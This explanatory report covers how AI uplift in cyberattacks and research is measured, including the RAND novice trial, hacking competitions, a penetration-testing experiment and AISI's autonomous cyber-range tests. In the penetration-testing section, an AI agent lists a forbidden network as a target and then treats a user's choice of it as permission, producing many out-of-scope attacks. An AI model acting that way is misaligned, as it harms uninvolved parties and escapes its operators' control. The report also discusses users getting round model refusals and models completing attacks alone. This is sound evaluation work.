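# Measuring AI uplift in cyber operations, scientific discovery and military research

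## What uplift means and what kinds of evidence can show it

AI uplift is the change in success, speed, cost or quality that access to an artificial intelligence system causes, compared with doing the same work without it. If a team of analysts finishes a job in four days with a language model and would have needed ten days without one, the uplift is six days. Governments and AI companies measure uplift to help them make decisions such as whether to release a model and which safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules) to apply. They watch most closely for strategically significant gains, meaning those large enough to change what states can do to one another or must do to protect themselves.

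"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments in this field, collects several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply the term to any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has used it for the help AI might give to people who want to do harm. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no humans in the comparison. The word also suggests a gain, although measured uplift can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run experiments in this field, calls the term a misnomer because some studies find that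 people do no better with AI.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is always measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the figure more than the choice of model. In an invented example, a novice completes a task 60% of the time with a current model, 5% with no tools, 35% with internet search, 55% with last year's model and 75% with help from a skilled colleague. The current model's uplift can then be correctly reported as 55, 25, 5 or minus 15 percentage points, depending on which of these baselines is used.

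Safety tests usually compare AI with internet search. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, researchers often give one group AI tools and have a control group do the same tasks with only basic internet access. This used to keep AI out of the control group, but search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and participants can ask a chatbot at home. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which timed people reproducing published research with and without an AI coding agent, let its control group use documentation and forums but barred all generative AI, and had participants add a code to every Google query to turn off the AI summary. These rules preserve the comparison, but the trial then measures AI against a way of working that fewer and fewer people use.

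Comparing each new model with the one before has a different weakness, because small gains can add up unnoticed. If six releases each add 5 points, no single release looks alarming, but the total gain is 30. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Using a baseline from a fixed date avoids it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons. For AI research, a model reaches the company's "High" threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024.

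The right comparison depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model would add to those already available, because withholding it would not take those away. A defence ministry that wants to know how much the threat has changed in five years needs the older, fixed reference point. A figure produced for one of these purposes can mislead when used for the other.

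### Points and ratios

Even with the comparison settled, there is more than one way to state the size of a change. In another invented example, AI access raises the success rate from 10% to 20% on a hard task and from 80% to 90% on an easier one.

| Invented case | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Fall in failures | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 points | 2 | about 11% | 2.25 |
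| 80% to 90% | 10 points | 1.125 | 50% | 2.25 |

The difference in success rates is the same for both tasks. The ratio of success rates shows a much larger effect on the hard task, while the proportional fall in failures shows a larger effect on the easy one. The odds (successes divided by failures) rise by the same factor in both. All of these measures are legitimate. Someone estimating how many attacks will succeed needs the difference, while a defender who relies on attackers nearly always failing may care more that the attackers' success rate has doubled.

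Ratios draw attention most easily when the starting rate is low. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts "almost five times" more likely to write workable plans for one difficult laboratory procedure than the internet alone did. A fivefold rise could take a group's success rate from 1% to 5% or from 18% to 90%, which would be very different results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers report effects in their original units as well as in a standardised form, with a confidence interval (the range of effect sizes compatible with the data).

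Tasks with many steps widen the gap further. If an attack chain (a sequence of steps that must all succeed) has five independent steps that each work half the time, the whole chain succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 60% raises the chain's to about 8%. An increase of one fifth at each step therefore multiplies the overall success rate by about two and a half, although the attacker still fails more than nine times in ten.

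### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of uplift shift between three questions, even though the answers often differ: whether AI helps a person do the work, what a model can do without human help, and whether outcomes in the world have changed.

Much of the striking evidence concerns models working alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By December 2026, two models had completed AISI's simulation of a research company's network, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Neither result measures uplift, because neither test involved a person working with the model. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science problems, does not measure uplift either, and it leaves testing human experts on the problems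 to future work. Its scores can be used to compare models, but they do not show how much a working scientist would gain from using one.

A model's performance on its own is relevant to how much it can help a person. If a model can complete a whole task, anyone who can direct it can in effect complete that task too, unless safeguards prevent it. The size of the gain depends on what the person could already do. A novice may go from never succeeding to succeeding often, while an expert team that already succeeded every time saves some hours and perhaps some money.

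Two news reports on Britain describe outcomes in the world, which are a different kind of evidence. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their AI agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get.

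The September report and the November warning give counts of different things, so the warning should not be read as reversing the report. A criminal group that switches to AI tools may be replacing attacks it would otherwise have made by hand, so AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total number of attacks, and the damage they do, change less. To know whether AI changed outcomes, we need the total and some idea of what it would have been without AI.

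### What people expect AI to provide

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, separates three kinds of risk from AI in cyber operations. "Capability uplift" gives cyber skills to people who lacked them, so more actors can launch sophisticated attacks. "Throughput uplift" lets attackers work faster and at greater scale. Autonomous systems create new risks because software agents can scout targets, deceive people or carry out attacks without a person directing each step.

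Some stages of an attack have always required months of expert labour, which has kept most people from carrying them out. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is AI suddenly reducing that labour. They propose to track this much as economists track inflation, by taking a representative "basket" of attacks and regularly estimating the time, labour and knowledge each stage requires, and how easily an attacker can repeat it. In early 2025 they judged, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and from tests of a model that is now long out of date, that AI was providing speed and scale but not yet disruptive change.

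A single incident can involve more than one kind of uplift. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to carry out a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The attacker's lack of skill points to capability uplift, and the breadth of the attack points to throughput. GAO reports that AI also helps defenders, for instance to find flaws in source code, so an attacker's uplift is not the same as the net change in danger.

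In science, people expect AI to speed up searching literature and data, proving theorems, designing molecules and experiments, and testing candidate solutions. The economics differ from those of a cyberattack. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gives a rough example. Half a dozen specialists, each paid $20,000 a month, might take a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea on a hard mathematical problem. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Each AI attempt would then cost well under a dollar, and would be worth making even if its chance of success were a millionth of the human team's.

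That argument depends on two conditions. First, answers must be quick and easy to check, as when a computer can verify a proof, but not when a drug needs years of trials. Second, the attempts must differ from one another, because a thousand ideas with the same blind spot are roughly as useful as one. If either condition fails, AI may still speed up the thinking without shortening the experiments.

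For military work Generous and colleagues give a list of threats, which they confine to the nuclear field:

- new ways to disrupt command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces
- breakthroughs in missile technology
- more potent attacks on supply chains
- better decisions than the opponent's as a crisis escalates
- new possibilities for small groups with few resources to build weapons

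The authors measured none of these expectations. They write that as of November 2025 AI had not, to their knowledge, produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, and they warn that a country with one would keep it secret. They also argue for a large new computing programme at laboratories like their own, which is a reason to treat the list as a guide to what to look for and not as a forecast. The items on it would also need quite different measures. One might compare development times for missiles, but better decisions in a crisis are much harder to score, since nobody can run the same crisis twice.

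### The kinds of evidence

A human uplift trial gives some people AI access, withholds it from others and compares their results. If access is assigned at random, the trial can show that AI caused a difference for those people on those tasks, but not what would happen with other people, later models or other routes to the same goal. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* is a trial of this type in which half the participants received AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for well-scoped claims from such trials, covering the population and task, the AI access, the change in the outcome, the comparison and the period. If any of these cannot be specified, the claim usually goes further than the evidence.

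Researchers cannot recruit real spies or terrorists, so they have to use stand-ins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that a truly representative group is probably impossible and that most such studies are expected to rely on college students. Results also depend on how well participants use AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew lessons from a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work over eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Such a trial measures both the model's ability and the users' ability to exploit it, and 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to get help with their experiments. A null result may therefore reflect a weak model or users who had not yet learned to use a strong one.

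Autonomous capability tests assess a model without a human user. They include attacks on simulated networks and estimates of the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. These tests can show that a model can complete a defined task under set conditions, but not that an attacker or a scientist would get the same result outside the test. They can also understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI has shown that raising the limit on a model's computing effort changes its measured ability, so a failure may only mean that the model reached that limit. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that software maintainers would reject many AI-written solutions that had passed automated tests.

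Records of use, such as company logs and misuse reports, can show that people used AI in an operation, but they seldom show what would have happened without it. If a firm speeds up after adopting AI, the cause may be better staff hired in the same year. Misuse reports also leave out any misuse that nobody detected.

Counts of results, such as theorems, software flaws or new materials, can show that AI produced something and, where the results can be checked, that they are sound. They do not show how many attempts failed or how soon people would have got the same results without AI. Generous and colleagues try to estimate the latter by extending past trends. Accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016, and they estimate that at that pace the field would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI system AlphaFold achieved.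 The gap is so wide that AI very probably made a large difference, but the exact number of decades is much less certain because it depends on the assumption that no other method would have broken the trend.

Official judgements can show what a government believes, sometimes based on secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them. They are usually expressed in terms of probability. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), for example, rates AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. Such judgements are most useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. In January 2024 the NCSC published a table of the uplift it expected over two years for different kinds of attacker, from well-resourced states to novice criminals, and said the effect would be uneven. In May 2025 it predicted that up to 2027 AI would increase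 the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of threat. The agency's November 2026 report, which describes familiar weaknesses and faster attackers, fits that prediction fairly well, but it is not an independent check because the same agency wrote both.

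## The RAND trial of people attacking with and without AI

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers carry out cyberattacks. Attackers had already begun to misuse AI, but nobody knew how the added danger varied with their skill. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Some participants were novices, and the others, whom RAND calls technical participants, were fairly advanced computer users, some with a background in cybersecurity.

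RAND randomly assigned half of the participants to use AI tools and the other half to work without AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out the models' advice themselves.

The challenges formed three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI users did somewhat better than participants without AI, and those who completed a challenge did so faster.

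| Difference with AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

RAND says its estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly produce differences this large. The differences in speed were not significant either.

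Another weakness of the speed figures is that they compare only people who finished. Those people may differ between the two groups, even though random assignment made the groups alike at the start. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish, and weaker novices take longer, the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

### What a trial of this size can detect

An experiment's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI programming tools, recommends calculating power before an evaluation starts and reporting the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the experiment can reliably tell apart from noise.

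RAND's total sample was not small for this field. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants in the 16 uplift studies they discussed with researchers. But RAND split its participants by skill as well as by AI access, so each comparison within a skill tier includes far fewer people.

Suppose the trial had four groups of 39, everyone attempted the easiest chain, and 40% of novices completed it without AI and 58% with it. The 95% confidence interval around that 18-point gain would run from about minus 4 to plus 40 points. The result would be compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the novices' success rate. If AI truly added 18 points, a trial of this size would produce a significant difference only a little more than a third of the time. To detect the gain four times out of five, the usual target, RAND would have needed about 235 novices, more than the total number of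 participants in the trial. The true numbers will differ from these, but a null result from a trial this small is not proof that AI made no difference.

On the hard chains, with 39 people in each group and nobody succeeding without AI, at least six people would have to succeed with AI before the usual test for small samples counted the difference as significant. If AI raised the success rate from zero to 5%, the trial would almost certainly miss it. A criminal group that can try hundreds of targets might value that increase highly.

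Nearly everyone with AI failed the hard chains too, so these chatbots cannot have raised these people's success rate on them by many percentage points. A count of completed chains doesn't show how close anyone came, because it records a person who stopped one step short the same way as a person who never got started.

Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of markets in which AI agents trade, calculates the smallest effect that each comparison could have detected. In one setting, that effect was larger than the entire error the treatment could have removed, so the paper draws no conclusion from the null result.

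### Getting started and carrying out the attack

RAND looked at progress along the chains, and novices gained most on the first questions. It calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. "Execution" uplift, by contrast, would be a boost at every step of the attack.

In the earlier five-step example, a gain of one fifth at every step multiplied the number of completed attacks by about two and a half, while the same gain at the first step alone would multiply it by only 1.2. Onboarding help therefore does less for any one attacker, but it can bring in people who would otherwise have given up within the hour. RAND advises AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and security teams to expect attackers who persist longer.

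The evidence that AI does not help with execution is weaker than the evidence that it helps with onboarding. If people must pass the early questions to reach the later ones, AI may help weaker novices get that far, and the AI users who reach the later questions will then be less able on average than the people who got there unaided. They could perform no better on those questions even if AI were helping them. A cleaner test would start everyone in the middle of a chain, with the earlier steps already done.

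Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards in place, which is what a company needs to know about its own product. Its results are less informative about attackers who use a model with weaker safeguards or know how to word a request.

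How often a model refuses requests can also change during a study. A researcher running a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that a model refused far more often after an update, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. The researcher said that participants from before and after such a change are not comparable.

### Overtaken before publication

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, when the newest models in the trial were about nine months old. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have increased nearly fourfold over those nine months.

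RAND soon tested the effect of this by giving its own challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

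RAND did not simply repeat the trial, probably because that would have meant recruiting and paying another group of people, and the next model might have been out by the time the trial ended. A new model, by contrast, can attempt an old set of challenges in an afternoon.

The retest does not measure uplift, since no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, which is plausible given how little the researchers contributed. Conclusions about real attacks require more caution, because nobody was defending the targets. Also, one model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, so not every run began from scratch. RAND concludes that such challenges may be close to saturation and that future tests need active defenders, who can notice an intruder and respond.

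The trial remains reasonable evidence about what novices could do with the chatbots of August 2025, but when it was published, it was already wrong as a guide to what a novice could do.

### Was it the model or the user?

The retest used newer models and had them act on their own instead of advising a person. A live hacking competition helps to separate the effects of these two changes. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 contestants, mostly undergraduates, over 24 hours. The contest had 17 newly written "capture the flag" challenges, in which players recover a hidden piece of text to prove that they have solved a security problem. Contestants could use a chat assistant running three Claude models, and the researchers also tested autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models.

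The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, for less than $100. That would have placed it second among the human teams. Claude Code with Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, solved 8 of the 17 challenges. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, which inflates their results slightly. Even so, some of the weak uplift in RAND's trial probably came from people using the models through a chat window, and not only from the limits of the models' abilities.

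The contestants' chat logs support the same conclusion. Those with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. People new to AI often pasted in a whole challenge, asked the assistant to solve it, and asked again when that failed. They also received 91% of the refusals, sometimes because they had worded a request badly. One contestant with no security background instead kept asking questions to learn the missing concepts, and finished second among the complete beginners.

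All 41 participants had access to AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it, and those who were good with AI may have been better at solving problems generally. But the pattern fits what an interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues, that a novice who has never used AI may gain almost nothing from it at first, then succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A finding of no uplift can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

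### Teams that chose AI for themselves

Competitions can have far more participants, but they let teams decide whether to use AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not in its report *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. The teams had 72 hours in November 2025 to attempt 36 challenges. The report's headline result is that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the other teams.

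That figure depends heavily on which teams are counted and how the results are averaged. Hack The Box calculated the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge that very few human teams solved can greatly raise the average. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio was similar, 1.69, among the top 5% of teams, although the AI teams there worked about four times as fast. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

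Teams were not randomly assigned agents, so the 120 that brought them may have been more skilled or more committed. A later contest gives some reason to suspect this. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark used agents, but only 33 of the top 100 did. Stronger teams may have been more likely to adopt AI. Over two years, the median solve also moved from 26 hours into the contest to 13.8, but the challenges, the entrants and their tools all changed, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to AI.

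### Penetration testers with and without AI

The clearest positive result comes from a smaller experiment, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people carried out a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to reveal a network's weaknesses. The researchers paired participants by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have AI. Everyone had eight hours on an identical copy of a simulated network, part of which they could reach only by first breaking into its outer layer. The AI group used Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers picked partly because it rarely refused authorised security work.

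People with AI made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for people without it. Their average score, weighted by the seriousness of the findings, was 66 compared with 27, though the highest individual score went to someone without AI. The AI user did better on both measures in 18 of the 20 pairs, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI made findings on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

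Yu and colleagues found this with about a quarter as many participants as RAND, and their design helps explain how. They counted findings, which captures partial progress, whereas counting completed chains records only success or failure. They also paired people of similar experience, which removed some of the noise. All 40 participants broke into the outer layer, so mass failure did not hide differences. The study also tested something different from RAND's, because it gave people who could already attack a network a later model that could act by itself and seldom refused. Its result does not contradict RAND's, and it does not show that a complete beginner would gain as much.

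The researchers also ran the AI without a person. It made 22 findings, more than the average AI user, but never reached the internal network. They take this as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either alone. One run is weak evidence for that, since seven of the 20 people using AI didn't reach the internal network either. The logs still make the idea plausible. The AI working alone kept probing one program, while a participant who had stalled on that program sent the AI to another, which led into the internal network.

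The gains came with a loss of control. Fifteen of the 20 AI users attacked or scanned something outside the permitted area, compared with two of those working alone, and four people accounted for most of the 505 such actions. In one case the AI listed a forbidden network as a possible target, the participant chose it, and the AI then treated that choice as permission. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a Carnegie Mellon paper on hacking competitions, describes similar behaviour among contestants, some of whom appeared unable to fully supervise or predict the systems they were running. Stray attacks may not matter to a criminal, but they would be a drawback for a government trying to hit one target without affecting its neighbours.

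## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of models attacking alone

RAND's retest, in which a model solved every challenge with almost no human help, resembles AISI's regular tests of models attacking alone. In some of these tests, models attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and AISI uses the results to estimate how fast they are improving. In others, they attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can safely attempt an attack from start to finish.

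### How a time horizon works

In a self-contained task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). AISI combines the results into a single figure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that a model completes with a stated probability.

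AISI first measures or estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Experts were timed working through more than a third of the tasks, and for the rest AISI relies on experts' estimates. Models then attempt the tasks, and the institute records how often they succeed. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, so researchers can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which a model succeeds, say, 80% of the time.

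Researchers usually fit a logistic curve, which has this formula:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. An invented model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then perform like this:

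| Expert time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a time horizon of one hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, so a time horizon means little without a stated success level.

The level that matters depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who must complete many steps in a row needs each one to work reliably, while an attacker who can easily retry can accept much worse odds. Ten independent attempts at the four-hour task in the table would have an 89% chance of at least one success, as long as the failures did not alert anyone.

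AISI focuses on the length of tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take experts. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The model itself may need more or less time. The figure averages over very uneven abilities, since models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and complete others that people find hard. AISI limits the claim to tasks similar to its own, which cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

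### What a doubling time means

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

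A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. Over two years, the factors are 8 and about 34, so a 16-minute horizon would reach about two hours at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

The estimate depends on only a few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. No single model is therefore responsible for the trend.

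Errors in the human times are a separate problem. If every task time were twice as long as it should be, all the horizons would also be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If AISI had overestimated only the longest tasks, recent models' horizons would be too long and progress would look too fast, because recent models are much better at those tasks than older models are. The evidence is also thinnest for the longest tasks, since only six take eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them.

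### When the models stopped failing

Two models released after February 2026 did much better than the trend predicted. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

Such good results are a problem for the method, because fitting the curve requires failures. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. If a model never fails, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. AISI calculates its margin of error by drawing 1,000 random samples of its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon for each. When almost every long run succeeds, almost every sample has the same results on long tasks, and nothing in the data sets an upper limit on the horizon. The test is then saturated, meaning that models pass it so often that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. AISI could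 say that both models had beaten the trend, but not by how much, or whether a new and faster trend had begun.

The tasks would have reached this point earlier without a strict token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.) AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and says that without this cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. When the institute removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt too, so its earlier failures on that task came from the budget, not a lack of ability.

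The token cap makes old and new models comparable, but the horizon then partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. A well-funded attacker has no reason to keep to the same limit. The cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is, since AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

### A separate estimate

Lyptus Research, a firm that studies AI safety, made its own estimate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The period since 2019 begins with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a time horizon of 30 seconds, and ends with models that complete tasks of about three hours. A doubling time of 5.7 months implies growth of about 4.3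 times a year, which is somewhat slower than AISI's February estimate and considerably faster than its November one.

Lyptus measured horizons at 50% success with 2 million tokens, so its three hours is not directly comparable with AISI's 16 minutes. On the simple curve in the table, three hours at 50% would be 45 minutes at 80%. Doubling times are easier to compare, because they are the same at every success level if the curve is equally steep for every model. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both 50% and 80%, which gives that assumption some support.

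The Lyptus study also shows how much the token budget can change a model's measured horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase that large would take about ten months of progress, so anyone who compares two published horizons without checking the budgets could mistake the effect of a larger budget for progress in the models. The researchers take the jump as a sign that they are still underestimating how fast models are improving.

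For a third comparison, AISI used data from METR's software engineering tests and calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, again at 80% success. The three sets of results come from different tasks, so their agreement makes it unlikely that one badly chosen set produced the trend. But the studies share some weaknesses, because Lyptus took its method from METR and the studies rely on many of the same companies' models. The agreement is good evidence that horizons on tasks of this kind have doubled every four to six months since 2024, but much weaker evidence about attacks on real organisations.

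### Attacks on whole networks

According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute began building its own ranges because the public "capture the flag" challenges it had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models, and rarely included the monitoring that a real network would have. A range requires a model to plan, carry information from one step to the next, and recover when something fails.

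AISI's first corporate range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The attacker starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI counted the steps each model completed, so it could measure improvement long before any model finished the attack. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

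The best run reached step 22 of 32, but that overstates how close the model came to finishing the attack. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, and only about 6 of those for the first 22 steps. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. AISI has elsewhere put the total at 20 hours, so these estimates are uncertain even though its own staff designed the network.

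Performance here also rose "log-linearly" with the token budget, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to about 16. The person running the model needs more money to get this improvement but no extra skill.

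In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The gap between the two Mythos versions is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

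Long attack chains tend to show abrupt jumps like this one, from no completions to several within a few months. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent 90% chance of success, a model would finish about 3% of its runs. It would need 96.3% per step to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. Models can retry a failed step, so the real figures will differ. Even so, counts of completed attacks can give little warning that models are about to go from almost never solving a range to usually solving it.

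The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. The newest models in the original comparison averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. Mythos Preview failed on it in April, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The failure was therefore weak evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

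AISI calls both networks small and undefended. Completing them shows that a model can sustain a long attack without help, which self-contained tasks cannot show. The tests did not establish whether a model could break into a well-run network, so AISI worked with the NCSC on harder ranges to find out.

### Zero Energy

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design. Its developers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not include a deliberately weak route for models to find. The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test as a way to find out whether a model can discover a route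 that nobody planted.

A success means more when the designers have not planted a route into the network, but a failure is harder to interpret. Designers who plant a route know that a good enough attacker can get in. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI would not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two of the three OpenAI models it tested succeeded in every run they completed. The models received only an objective, which was to take administrative control of a company's research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of a typical solution.

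| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. In AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk.

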